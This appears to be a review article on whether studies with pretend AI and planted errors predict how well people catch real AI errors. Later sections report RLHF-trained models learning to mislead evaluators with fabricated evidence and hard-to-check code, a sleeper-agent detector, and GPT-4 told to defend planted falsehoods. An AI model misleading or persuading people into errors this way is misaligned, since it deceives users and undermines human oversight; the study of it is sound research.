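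A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, so it can show whether behaviour differs from stated responses across a whole field. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combines 440 effect sizes from experiments with 76,142 people, mostly comparing responses to an AI with responses to a human. The mean effect is d = −0.21, a small aversion to AI. If responses follow a bell curve, the average response to the AI is less favourable than about 58% of responses to the human. The meta-analysis's online results, titled *Descriptive Statistics*, give a 95% confidence interval of −0.29 to −0.14 for this mean and a prediction interval of −1.20 to 0.78, the range in which the true effect in a new study would probably lie. A new study could therefore find strong aversion or strong appreciation without contradicting the average.

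According to the abstract, effects are smaller in studies with greater ecological validity, meaning those that more closely resemble real situations. The online results include four comparisons relevant to this claim.

| Feature of the study | Effects with the feature | Mean d with it | Mean d without it | p for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured behaviour | 67 | −0.14 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
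| Payoffs that depended on the response | 52 | −0.16 | −0.22 | 0.54 |
| Field setting | 21 | −0.25 | −0.21 | 0.80 |
| Material richer than text | 43 | −0.26 | −0.20 | 0.68 |

None of the differences is statistically reliable, and the last two are in the opposite direction to the claim. The comparison for behaviour supports the claim best, with a gap of 0.09 (95% confidence interval about −0.07 to 0.25). That interval is consistent with aversion in behaviour being anywhere from slightly stronger than in other responses to absent.

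The abstract's claim may rest on a different pattern in the same results. In all four rows, the mean for the less realistic studies is reliably below zero, and the mean for the more realistic ones is not. This is weak evidence that the effect shrinks as studies become more realistic, because the realistic groups are small and their means are uncertain. The clearest example is the field studies, whose mean is further from zero than that of the other studies and misses significance only because it comes from 21 effects. An analysis that combined several features of realism might find a trend that these single comparisons miss, but the published comparisons are not enough to tell whether measuring behaviour changes the answer.

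Only about 15% of the effects come from measured behaviour, and 90% come from studies that presented their material as text alone. A text-only study need not be a vignette study, since written advice is also text, but together the two figures suggest that studies have mostly asked people to read about AI and give an opinion. The label "behavioral" also covers more than measured behaviour. The online results class 131 effects as behavioural responses, as distinct from feelings and judgements, but count only 67 effects as behavioural outcomes. At least 64 of the 131 must therefore be something else, presumably intentions such as a stated willingness to use a product.

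Vignettes also tend to omit how good each advisor is, so readers have to guess. In a 2006 study by Promberger and Baron, people who imagined themselves as patients followed a doctor's recommendation to have an operation more often than a computer's. Logg and colleagues argue that such a result is hard to interpret because it is unclear how much weight a single doctor's opinion deserves. Participants who preferred the doctor may have just assumed that the doctor knew more.

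The meta-analysis gives this objection some support. The mean effect was −0.27 when the human in the comparison was an expert (355 effects) and 0.01 when the human was not, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.012). Logg and colleagues compared their algorithm with ordinary participants. Part of the gap between aversion in stories and appreciation in experiments may therefore come from who the human is rather than from whether the decision is real.

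Judgements of competence are an especially doubtful guide to behaviour. In studies from 2020 onwards, the mean for cognitive responses, such as ratings of an AI's performance, was 0.02, so the earlier aversion had disappeared. The mean for responses classed as behavioural was still −0.19. Someone who relied on competence ratings alone would have concluded that people had stopped resisting AI. However, the online results include no test of the difference between the two means, and the behavioural mean includes those presumed intentions.

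### Stronger attitudes, weaker behaviour

A second meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), covers 442 effect sizes from 82,078 people and sorts them by context. Where people see AI as more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment, they prefer the AI (d = 0.27). In all other contexts they prefer the human (d = −0.50). Appreciation is stronger for attitudes than for behaviour. According to the supplement, each outcome was coded as either an attitude or a behaviour.

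Behaviour looks slightly more favourable to AI than other responses do in the first meta-analysis, and less favourable in the second. But the gap in the first may be chance, and the finding in the second concerns appreciation, which appears in contexts where people already lean towards AI. Both results would follow if behaviour shows a weaker preference than attitudes do, whether for or against AI. People who say they like the AI would follow it a little more than they follow a human, and people who say they dislike it would follow it a little less.

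If d is closer to zero for behaviour than for attitudes, that doesn't prove that people fail to act on what they say, because noise alone could produce the difference. The reliability of a measure is the share of the spread in its scores that reflects real differences and not chance. Random noise widens the spread, so it multiplies d by the square root of the reliability. As an invented example, suppose a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9 and a single bet has a reliability of 0.4. If the noise-free effect is 0.30 in one context and −0.25 in another, the questionnaire would show a d of about 0.28 in the first and −0.24 in the second, while the bet would show about 0.19 and −0.16.

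The other explanation is that people fail to act on the preferences they state, as Himmelstein and Budescu's forecasters did. Averages across studies can't show which explanation is right. Behavioural effects are also not always small. In Logg and colleagues' weight and dating experiments, labelling advice as coming from an algorithm had effects of 0.42 and 0.44 on the weight of advice, well above the second meta-analysis's average of 0.27 for contexts that favour AI.

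Differences between groups of studies are weak evidence. The first meta-analysis finds the strongest aversion towards robots (d = −0.83, from only 13 effects), while the second finds that appreciation is stronger for robots than for algorithms without a body. Studies of robots also differ from studies of algorithms in their tasks, participants and measures, as do behavioural studies from attitudinal ones. The articles in the first meta-analysis date from 2002 to 2023 and those in the second from 2000 to 2022, so neither contains much evidence about chatbots built on large language models.

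### Preferring an AI and catching its errors

How well people supervise an AI depends on the share of its errors they accept, so even a perfect measure of whether they prefer its advice to a person's would not show how good their oversight is. Suppose editors at one publisher accept 60% of a chatbot's wrong dates and 70% of a colleague's, while editors at another accept 10% of the chatbot's and 5% of the colleague's. The first group shows aversion to the chatbot and the second shows appreciation, yet the first accepts six times as large a share of the chatbot's errors.

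Weight of advice can't fill this gap, because it is calculated without the correct answer. In the photograph experiment, the advice was one pound from the truth, so following it nearly always helped and participants had no error to catch. In another experiment, which included worse advice, Logg and colleagues gave 301 online workers and 70 US national security professionals the same advice on several questions. The professionals largely ignored advice from either source. When the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, they were less accurate than the online workers, averaged over three forecasts.

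One of the three forecasts was whether a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage before the end of 2016. The advice put the chance at 12%, and the sanctions came on 29 December. Anyone who had started above 12% and moved towards the advice made their forecast worse. The professionals' reluctance to follow advice would have helped them on this question, though not because they had noticed anything wrong with the advice. In signal-detection terms, they were more willing to override any advice (a difference in the criterion, c), not better at telling good advice from bad (sensitivity, d′).

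The betting studies come closer to oversight because participants saw the model make mistakes, but they did not have to find them. The researchers displayed the true result after every forecast, so the experiments measured how people react to errors they know about. An editor working with a chatbot has to notice a wrong date before it can affect the editor's opinion of the chatbot. An editor who misses it is in much the same position as Logg and colleagues' participants, who had seen no errors and leaned towards the algorithm.

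Daschner and Obermaier observe in *Do We Use Relatively Bad (Algorithmic) Advice?* that researchers have worked increasingly hard to get people to use algorithmic advice but have largely ignored the risk that the advice is bad. If a study gives everyone good advice, a treatment that reduces aversion to algorithmic advice will look like an improvement, even if it would also make people more likely to accept bad advice.

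## Whether people treat a pretend AI like a working one

An editor might treat canal dates from a simulated AI differently from dates supplied by a working chatbot because the editor doubts that there is an AI at all. Even an editor who believes in the AI may behave differently if it is slower or more accurate than a real one, or makes different mistakes. Researchers can detect doubt by asking participants afterwards whether they believed the story, but the answers won't show whether the pretend AI behaved like a real one.

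In Collins's view, findings from fake AI generalise only if the deception worked and the substitute produced the same behaviour as the real thing, and researchers rarely test these assumptions. *We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2022), a review of 138 experiments on how people interact with automated agents, supports a more relaxed position. Alekseev and Strobel report its observation that the details of an AI's implementation often affect people's behaviour less than the idea that they are dealing with an AI instead of a human. If so, a simulated AI is nearly as good a test as a working chatbot.

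The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the review's point is about how people treat an AI compared with a human. That difference could be the same for a crude AI and a sophisticated one even if people caught far more of the crude one's errors. Implementation did matter in one experiment described in the review's working-paper version, Chugunova and Sele (2020). People conformed to robots about as often as to humans, but only until they lost trust in faulty robots, and faults are the implementation detail that matters most for oversight.

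### The same system with and without a hidden person

The closest thing to a direct test is *Differences in User Responses to a Wizard-of-Oz versus Automated System* (Thomason and Litman, 2013), which compared two versions of a program that taught university students basic physics. The program showed each question on a screen and read it aloud, and the student answered by speaking. A hidden person judged whether the answers were correct for 21 students, while speech-recognition and language software did this for another 25. The rest of the program was the same, and nobody told the first group about the hidden person.

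The software's judgements were 87% accurate. Most of its mistakes (72%) were right answers marked wrong, which could send a student into unnecessary remedial questions. The two groups therefore saw some questions at different rates, so Thomason and Litman compared the answers one question at a time. For each of 3,576 answers to 111 questions, they measured 10 features of sound, such as pitch and loudness, and 69 features of vocabulary. At least one feature differed between the groups on 61 questions, which accounted for 67% of the answers.

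That headline figure is weak evidence because testing 79 features at the usual 5% threshold would produce about four chance differences per question, or somewhat fewer since short answers leave many vocabulary categories empty. Thomason and Litman discarded features that also differed between two random groups of students, but this removes few chance differences because one that appears in the first comparison will seldom appear in the second.

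The pattern of the differences is better evidence. Pronoun use differed on ten questions, and students with the hidden person used more pronouns on all ten. When the tutor asked how the directions of two forces compared, nine students with the hidden person answered "they are opposite" and three said just "opposite". Among students with the software, two gave the longer answer and eight the shorter one. Thomason and Litman also trained a simple program to guess from an answer which version the student had used. It beat the baseline on 21 of 97 questions, compared with about five at most expected by chance.

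Thomason and Litman suspect that students lost confidence in software that misjudged them, and adapted by giving short, over-articulated answers. One student took almost four seconds to pronounce "yes". If this is right, the hidden person was too accurate to be a good stand-in for the software, and Thomason and Litman suggest adding deliberate mistakes. Editors who spend an hour with an unusually accurate pretend chatbot might likewise relax more than they would with a real one.

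The study can't establish that explanation. The students came from two separate experiments and weren't randomly assigned between them, so the groups may have differed from the start. The study also measured how students spoke, not whether they noticed the tutor's mistakes.

A larger comparison has similar limits. Elmers, Inoue and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis and Detection of Differences in Spoken User Behaviors*, analysed 282 Japanese conversations with ERICA, a humanlike robot. In some sessions ERICA ran on its own, and in others an operator secretly spoke through it. The robot either listened to people talk about topics such as food and travel, or gave them a mock job interview.

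| What users did | Listening: robot alone | Listening: operator | Interview: robot alone | Interview: operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters per stretch of speech | 9.9 | 10.6 | 14.0 | 11.5 |
| Stretches with a listening signal ("mhmm") | 10.7% | 11.8% | 9.5% | 17.1% |
| Stretches with laughter | 2.4% | 4.0% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

People laughed more with the hidden operator in both settings. They also spoke at greater length with the operator when ERICA listened, but more briefly when it interviewed them. Because the direction of this difference depended on the task, a researcher could not correct for the operator with a fixed adjustment.

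The differences in length are small, about 0.08 standard deviations for listening and 0.21 for interviews. Their p-values are below 0.001 partly because the tests treated 49,511 stretches of speech as separate observations, although they came from only 282 sessions. When a program judged from a single stretch whether an interviewee was talking to the operator, it was right 69% of the time, compared with 51% for always guessing the same answer. But it relied mainly on pitch and loudness, and the recordings span several years, so changes in recording conditions may have helped it.

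*Users and Wizards in Conversations* (2026) found that people rated a conversational robot differently depending on whether its hidden human operator used a restricted menu, an unrestricted menu or a virtual-reality headset, even though they never saw these controls. Only 38% of users reported no difference between the versions in how much a human was controlling the robot. In an earlier pilot with an expert operator, no user reported being aware of a human. Results from one Wizard-of-Oz study may therefore not apply to another, let alone to a working model.

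A limited search found no experiment that compares a hidden operator or a scripted AI with a working language model on the same task. The older comparisons are a poor substitute because language models' errors can be harder to notice. A student notices at once when a tutor marks a right answer wrong, but an editor may never notice that a chatbot got a date wrong. The difference between how people treat a pretend AI and a working one could therefore be smaller with language models than it was in 2013, or it could take a different form.

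### What belief changes on its own

Some experiments keep the system the same and change only what people believe about it. Chugunova and Sele describe a field experiment in which a company's chatbots made sales calls for financial services. The chatbots sold about as much as experienced salespeople when customers didn't know they were talking to a chatbot, but purchases fell by almost 80% when the chatbot disclosed this at the start of the call. The customers who knew also described the chatbots as less knowledgeable and less empathetic, though the call data showed no difference in performance.

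That experiment supports the view that thinking one is dealing with an AI can matter a great deal. This is a concern for Wizard-of-Oz studies, because a participant who guesses that a person is behind the screen may behave very differently from one who doesn't. Most such studies can't measure this effect. *A Wizard of Oz Study Simulating API Usage Dialogues* (2021), in which programmers questioned a pretend virtual assistant, notes that few Wizard-of-Oz experiments include a control group who know that a human is operating the system, because researchers consider it well established that people treat machines and humans differently. According to the paper, this difference is likely to shrink as assistants improve and people get used to them.

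A sham AI does nothing, so any effect must come from people's belief in it, as with a sugar pill in a drug trial. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), Kosch, Welsch and colleagues asked people online to unscramble words. In the first experiment, one group read that an adaptive system would make the puzzles easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers. Another read that an AI would adjust the puzzles by detecting stress through the webcam. A control group read that nothing would adapt. All 255 people in the analysis got the same 20 puzzles in random order.

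The group with the error-based system expected to do better than the control group, and still rated their own performance higher afterwards. The webcam group did not differ reliably from the control group on either measure. Actual scores were 71% in both the error-based and control groups and 68% in the webcam group, a difference that could be due to chance.

In the second experiment, 75 people solved 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve 24.4 with the AI and 21.1 without, but solved about 24 either way (d = −0.02), though they again rated their performance higher with the AI. People who expected more help from the AI tended to do relatively better with it (r = 0.28). The researchers did not assign people their expectations, so this correlation can't show that the expectations caused the improvement.

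The first experiment bears on oversight because people with the error-based system could check whether a mistake brought an easier word, as it was supposed to. Mistakes did not bring easier words, yet these people agreed more than the control group that the puzzles had adapted well, at 4.3 against 3.5 on a seven-point scale. Their average was barely above neutral, so they were hardly convinced, but as a group they had not noticed that the system did nothing.

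Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, tried to give people a negative view of a sham AI and mostly failed. They attached electrodes to 64 people and asked them to identify letters that flashed on a screen. Each person did the task once after being told that an AI would adjust the pace to their stress, and once after being told that the AI was off. About half read beforehand that the AI improved performance. The others read that it made performance worse, increased stress and was unreliable.

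Both groups thought the AI helped. On average, people estimated 142 correct answers out of 200 with the AI "on" and 130 with it off. In fact, they were only slightly faster with it on (604 milliseconds instead of 611) and only slightly more accurate (90.1% instead of 89.4%). In an online follow-up, 90 people read only the negative description. Those who had to prove they understood it no longer expected more correct answers with the AI, but they still expected to be faster.

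People's reactions also depend on the kind of AI they imagine. In Khadpe and colleagues' study, participants used a travel-booking chatbot played by professionals, after reading that it resembled, for example, a toddler, a recent graduate or a trained professional. The operators did not know which description a participant had read. Participants rated the chatbot more favourably when its description suggested low competence, although it always performed at a human level. Those who read a modest description may have been pleasantly surprised. Kloft and colleagues' sham AI did nothing that could surprise participants, which could explain why a negative description did not help it.

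In these experiments, participants' beliefs about the AI changed their expectations and ratings much more than their performance. If a scripted study reports only trust ratings, those ratings may therefore reflect how the AI was labeled and described more than what it did. The experiments don't show how much these beliefs affect overreliance, because the sham AIs gave no advice that participants could wrongly accept, and the evaluations of the pretend chatbot didn't measure whether people caught its mistakes.

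### Suspicious participants

Participants who have been deceived in earlier experiments may not believe the next one. Collins notes that many participants come from platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where some people spend their days completing studies. Researchers usually explain any deception at the end of a study, so these people learn repeatedly that the "AI" was fake. Economists avoid deception partly for this reason, but they recruit from the same platforms as researchers who use it.

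Suspicion could bias a study of oversight in either direction. Collins cites Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which a participant hears other people give an obviously wrong answer. Those who suspected a trick were less likely to go along with the group. Suspicious participants might similarly reject an AI's wrong dates because they expect a trap, which would make oversight seem better than it is. Other suspicious participants may accept everything to finish sooner, which would make oversight seem worse.

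Kloft and colleagues asked their 64 participants whether they had believed that an AI was adjusting the pace. Twenty-seven said yes, 27 said partially and 10 said no. The participants had answered printed advertisements and had no background in computer science, so regular participants on online platforms may be harder to fool. But the researchers asked this after revealing the deception, and some may have claimed suspicion they hadn't felt.

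Suppose a scripted study has the same mix of believers and doubters, and believers accept 60% of the AI's wrong answers. If only the 10 people who said no behave differently, overall overreliance could be anywhere from 51%, if they reject every wrong answer, to 66%, if they accept every one. If the 27 partial believers could also accept any share of the wrong answers, the range widens to between 25% and 83%. The true figure would probably lie well inside that range, but readers can't tell where from a belief check unless the study also reports overreliance separately for believers and doubters.

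Kloft and colleagues found that the effect of their sham AI on response times did not vary with whether participants believed in it. This is mildly reassuring, but a comparison with 10 disbelievers could easily miss a real difference, and the effect was only a few milliseconds.

Some participants don't understand what they are told about the pretend AI. In the word-puzzle experiments, Kosch and colleagues excluded 75 people from the first study and 19 of 100 from the second because they failed questions about the instructions. About a fifth of the participants therefore had no clear idea what the "AI" was meant to do, and a study without such questions would have counted them as people who had used an AI.

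Researchers who use a real model can still deceive participants about it. Collins describes an experiment in which Rastogi and colleagues told participants that a working model was 85% accurate. The researchers chose practice examples on which this was true, but the model's accuracy across its whole training set was 70.8%. In the main task, they also reversed some of its predictions, and the advice was right only 58.3% of the time. Rastogi and colleagues wanted to study how people become anchored to an AI's advice, but Collins objects that they had given participants good reason to trust it. Participants who followed wrong advice were partly relying on the researchers' statement, and an editor whose publisher had vouched for a chatbot might do the same.

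A deception that once worked may also stop working as people's idea of AI changes. Collins doubts that Logg and colleagues' participants understood that the "algorithm" advising them was only an average of other people's guesses. He says that in 2026 the same words would suggest a model that analyses text. It is hard to know what participants pictured in 2019, before ChatGPT. So even if every participant believed the story, older experiments may have measured reactions to an "AI" quite unlike what people imagine now.

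### Comparing results across studies

Without a direct test on language models, the next best evidence is a comparison of separate studies of pretend and working AI. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The supplement divides the results by type of AI. Its "Wizard of Oz" category follows Lai and colleagues' broad definition, which covers simulated AI. Deep learning means neural networks with many layers, while shallow models are simpler ones such as regressions.

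Each result is a Hedges' g, and a positive value means people working with the AI did better. The last row comes from a newer analysis, described below.

| AI in the study | Gain over humans alone | Compared with the better of human or AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Oz (65 effects) | 0.82 [0.56, 1.09] | −0.15 [−0.64, 0.35] |
| Deep learning (198) | 0.60 [0.45, 0.75] | −0.02 [−0.27, 0.24] |
| Shallow models (107) | 0.58 [0.42, 0.75] | −0.59 [−0.85, −0.33] |
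| Generative AI (1,955 and 171) | 0.53 [0.45, 0.61] | −0.35 [−0.52, −0.18] |

Pretend AI appears to help people more than deep learning does, by 0.82 − 0.60 = 0.22. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.265 and 0.15 to either side of the two estimates. If the estimates are independent, the margin for their difference is:

√(0.265² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.30

The difference therefore has a rough interval of −0.08 to 0.52, so pretend AI might help slightly less than deep learning or nearly twice as much. Because the interval includes zero, the difference isn't statistically reliable, and Vaccaro and colleagues don't list the type of AI among the factors that affected the gain over humans alone. But the interval is also far too wide to show that the two are equivalent.

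The other comparison is between people and AI working together and whichever of them is better alone. The type of AI did matter here (p = 0.026), but the contrast between pretend and real AI was not the largest. The Wizard-of-Oz and deep-learning results differ by 0.13 (rough interval −0.43 to 0.69), while the two kinds of working model differ by 0.57 (0.21 to 0.93). A scripted AI could therefore be a fair stand-in for one working model and a poor one for another, so it makes little sense to ask whether it resembles "real AI" in general.

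These comparisons can't isolate the effect of pretending, because nobody assigned experiments to a type of AI at random, and the tasks may differ between types. Across all the experiments, the gain over humans alone was 0.84 for tasks with images and 0.41 for tasks with text. That gap of 0.43 is about twice the 0.22 gap between pretend and deep-learning AI. If the Wizard-of-Oz studies had a modestly higher share of image tasks, that could explain a good part of the 0.22.

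The AI's accuracy is another possible cause, because researchers who script an AI choose how accurate it is. The gain over humans alone was 0.74 where the AI outperformed people and 0.40 where people outperformed the AI. If the AI was the stronger party 30 percentage points more often in Wizard-of-Oz studies than in deep-learning ones, that alone would produce a difference of about 0.3 × 0.34 = 0.10, nearly half of the difference found in the analysis. Accuracy may also help explain the poor result for shallow models. People working with shallow models scored 0.32 below the model alone, while people working with deep-learning models scored 0.61 above theirs, which suggests that the shallow models were much stronger relative to their users.

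Later papers also reported better results. Compared with the better of human or AI alone, the average rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from 2023. If one type of AI was more common in later papers, it would look better for that reason. Smaller studies reported larger gains over humans alone, which suggests publication bias. If the Wizard-of-Oz studies tended to be small, that could inflate their average. Vaccaro and colleagues say they had too few studies to examine how such factors combine.

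The 2024 analysis stopped in mid-2023 and contains little generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers later work on generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract their results. By October 2026 the agents had gathered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The analysis excludes Wizard-of-Oz studies, so it can't compare pretend and real AI by itself, but it gives a more current figure for real AI, an average gain of 0.53 over humans alone.

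That is 0.29 below the older Wizard-of-Oz average, with a rough interval of 0.01 to 0.57. This hints that pretend AI exaggerates how much a working language model helps, but the evidence is too weak to rely on. The two analyses cover different years and tasks and have different entry rules, as the older one accepted only experiments that also tested the AI alone. A small difference in any of these could create or remove the result, because the interval barely excludes zero. Vaccaro and colleagues also caution that features of the studies overlap, and that comparisons between groups of studies don't show what causes what.

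### Better performance without better checking

Even a perfect match between pretend and working AI on these measures would provide little evidence about oversight. Accuracy and overreliance can rise together, as in the used-car study. Suppose people answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time alone, and three groups of them work with an AI that is right 80% of the time.

| Group | Correct advice overridden | Wrong advice overridden | Final accuracy |
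|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 20% | 55% | 75% |
| Trusting | 10% | 15% | 75% |
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 80% |

The sceptical and trusting groups each gain 15 percentage points over people working alone, so they would have the same effect size (g) if their scores were similarly spread. But the sceptical group catches more than half of the AI's errors, while the trusting group catches about one in seven. The group that accepts everything gains the most but catches no errors. If participants in Wizard-of-Oz studies do benefit more from AI, one possible reason is that they follow it more readily, which would make them worse supervisors.

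The final accuracy of people working with an AI can sometimes show the minimum share of its errors that they caught. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which one task was to classify photographs of birds. People were right 81% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and together they were right 90% of the time. The AI made 27 errors in every 100 answers, so people must have corrected at least 17 of them, or 63%, to reach 90%.

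In identifying fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. These figures don't show whether people caught any of the AI's errors. For every 100 reviews, they may have caught no errors and spoiled four correct answers, or caught 20 and spoiled 24. The hotel reviews are closer to the usual situation, since the AI alone did better than people alone in 249 of the 370 results in the 2024 analysis. In those cases, adding people to the AI made performance worse on average (g = −0.54).

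## Whether planted errors are as hard to catch as the errors models make

Every wrong suggestion in the meal study missed the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, so anyone who noticed this pattern knew what to check on later plates. A language model's mistakes don't follow a single pattern like this. An experiment with planted errors can predict how many of a real model's errors people will miss only if the two kinds are about equally hard to catch.

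### Three sources of error

A wrong opening date for the Suez Canal can get into an experiment in three ways. A researcher can change 1869 to 1859 by hand in a correct paragraph, or instruct a live model to write the paragraph with 1859 as the date. The model can also get the date wrong without being told to, and someone finds the mistake afterwards. The first two are planted errors, and the third is a natural one.

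| | Edited in by hand | Model told to err | Natural error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Up to the writer | Usually high, because researchers avoid absurd errors | Anything from absurd to nearly undetectable |
| Fit with the surrounding text | The rest of the text may contradict it | The model can write the text to match | The model may build on the error or contradict itself |
| Clustering by topic | Wherever the researcher puts it | Wherever the researcher puts it | More common in topics the model handles badly |
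| If the user questions it | Fixed text can't reply | The model defends it if told to | The model may correct it or defend it |

Careless editing could make planted errors too easy to catch, because people can find errors by noticing contradictions in the text. If an edited paragraph says that a canal opened in 1859 and, two lines later, that the first ships passed through in 1869, a reader can see the problem without knowing the canal's history. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people handle false statements from chatbots, describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations were inconsistent.

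Few studies in this area use natural errors. The review lists 18 studies and how the AI's errors got into each. It describes the errors as "naturalistic" in only one, a medical trial, although in a few others the model also seems to have made errors without being told to.

### Bugs from contractors and bugs from ChatGPT

The closest comparison of planted and natural errors comes from computer code. OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. To test it, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues assembled two sets of faulty code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024).

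For the first set, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers. The researchers asked them to check that a critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. This requirement wasn't strictly enforced, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find. The second set contained ChatGPT's own bugs, which a person had already caught while rating its answers.

Other contractors, who typically had five years of Python experience, then reviewed the code, spending about 50 minutes on each example. Raters judged these reviews complete more often for the natural bugs than for the inserted ones, even though the inserted bugs were more severe on average. This suggests that experiments with planted errors underestimate how well people supervise models.

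The comparison is biased, though, because the natural set leaves out every bug that the first person missed. Suppose half of a model's bugs are obvious and reviewers catch 90% of them, while the other half are subtle and reviewers catch 10%. Reviewers would catch 50% of all the bugs. But nine out of ten bugs that a first reviewer catches would be obvious, so a second reviewer would catch 82% of that set. Inserted bugs with a catch rate of 60% would then seem harder to catch than natural bugs, even though reviewers catch only 50% of natural bugs overall.

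McAleese and colleagues also found signs of the natural errors that such a set leaves out. They ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, most of which weren't code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors who read its criticism agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Contractors who rated "flawless" answers again without a criticism lowered the rating that much in only 6% of cases. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and contractors may have lowered some ratings because the criticism sounded confident. The figures still suggest that a second human reader often misses the same natural errors as the first.

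Public records of AI mistakes probably also miss many of the errors that are hard to catch. Blanchard and colleagues cite a database that had collected 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026. Anyone can expose an invented court case by looking it up, but a real case that a model has subtly misdescribed is probably much less likely to end up in the database. A researcher who took "natural" errors from it would therefore get mostly easy ones.

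Raters also preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones on both sets of code, but its lead was larger with inserted bugs. They chose its reviews more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs, but McAleese and colleagues report only 63% for natural ones. Part of the drop may again come from selection, because a set of bugs that humans have caught favours human reviewers. Training may also have contributed, since most of CriticGPT's training examples contained inserted bugs, and one version learned to skip many types of error that were rare among them. People who practise on planted errors could develop the same blind spots, though the study didn't test this.

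Natural errors can also be very hard to catch. In a side experiment, the researchers had ChatGPT attempt difficult programming problems many times and paired a working solution with a faulty one. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which one worked, without running the code. They did worse as the problems got harder, and they struggled to tell the two solutions apart on the hardest ones. No one had tried to hide these bugs, which came from ChatGPT getting hard problems nearly right.

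### When training makes errors more convincing

Natural errors also differ from one model to another. Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly, or that a second model predicts they would. This could reward wrong answers that look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to reject.

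In their reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could read the full passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked and could run it on their own test cases. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs on the questions that both versions got wrong.

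| Task | What the training rewarded | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted ratings for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the models were barely more accurate, but people accepted 18 to 24 percentage points more of their errors. In the first row, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. They put in at least as much effort as before, using the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spending slightly longer on the programs after RLHF.

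Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which gave the error away. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it made up was more convincing. The wrong programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests. One program passed every test an evaluator wrote, but only 27% of the official ones. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study of natural errors, similarly found that as tasks became denser, people evaluating several chatbots relied more on how an answer looked and let well-formed wrong answers pass.

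Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that much of the effect may come from bugs in the training. The reading model received only the first 482 tokens (words or parts of words) of passages that average about 5,000, which left 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. The model that gave the rewards received none of the passage. The two models usually lacked the text needed to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so training could reward little besides arguments that sounded good.

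They repeated the training for the second row of the table with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell during training. They didn't repeat the part with human evaluators. They studied the programming task less closely, but found that training had cut off about a third of its problem descriptions too.

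The criticism weakens the explanation more than the measurements. People did accept more of the second model's errors, but if Chandna and colleagues are right, those errors came from a model that its developers had accidentally rewarded for bluffing, and ordinary RLHF may not produce them. The models were also tiny by current standards, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often people would accept a 2026 chatbot's errors. Still, people can accept a much larger share of errors from one version of a model than from another, even when both answer the same questions. A researcher who had carefully matched planted errors to the first version's would have badly underestimated how many of the second version's errors people accept.

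Wen and colleagues also tested an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity. A similar detector had been nearly perfect at spotting flawed code from a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write such code when it saw a certain trigger. Wen and colleagues' detector did little better than guessing on wrong programs from the RLHF model. This isn't direct evidence about human reviewers, but it is a reason not to test any method of oversight only on planted errors.

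### Telling a live model to be wrong

Researchers who want a real conversation but also control over the errors can instruct a live model to make mistakes. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, did this with GPT-4 and 77 people from two universities. Participants ranked items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word article about sneezing, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They had 15 minutes for each task.

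For the survival task, the researchers gave GPT-4 a wrong ranking and told it to justify that ranking. For the article, they planted 11 altered facts, such as a claim that sneezing flushes out cells, where the article says particulates. For the trip, they planted 20 false details, including wrong admission prices. They told GPT-4 to stand by the errors if a participant objected.

Some participants objected but then gave in. One asked GPT-4 for its ranking, disagreed, discussed the reasons and reported that "it convinced me". Others asked sensible questions, such as why salt tablets would be useful, but still relied heavily on the answer. People who kept more of the false travel details tended to paste text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while those who kept fewer pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the result.

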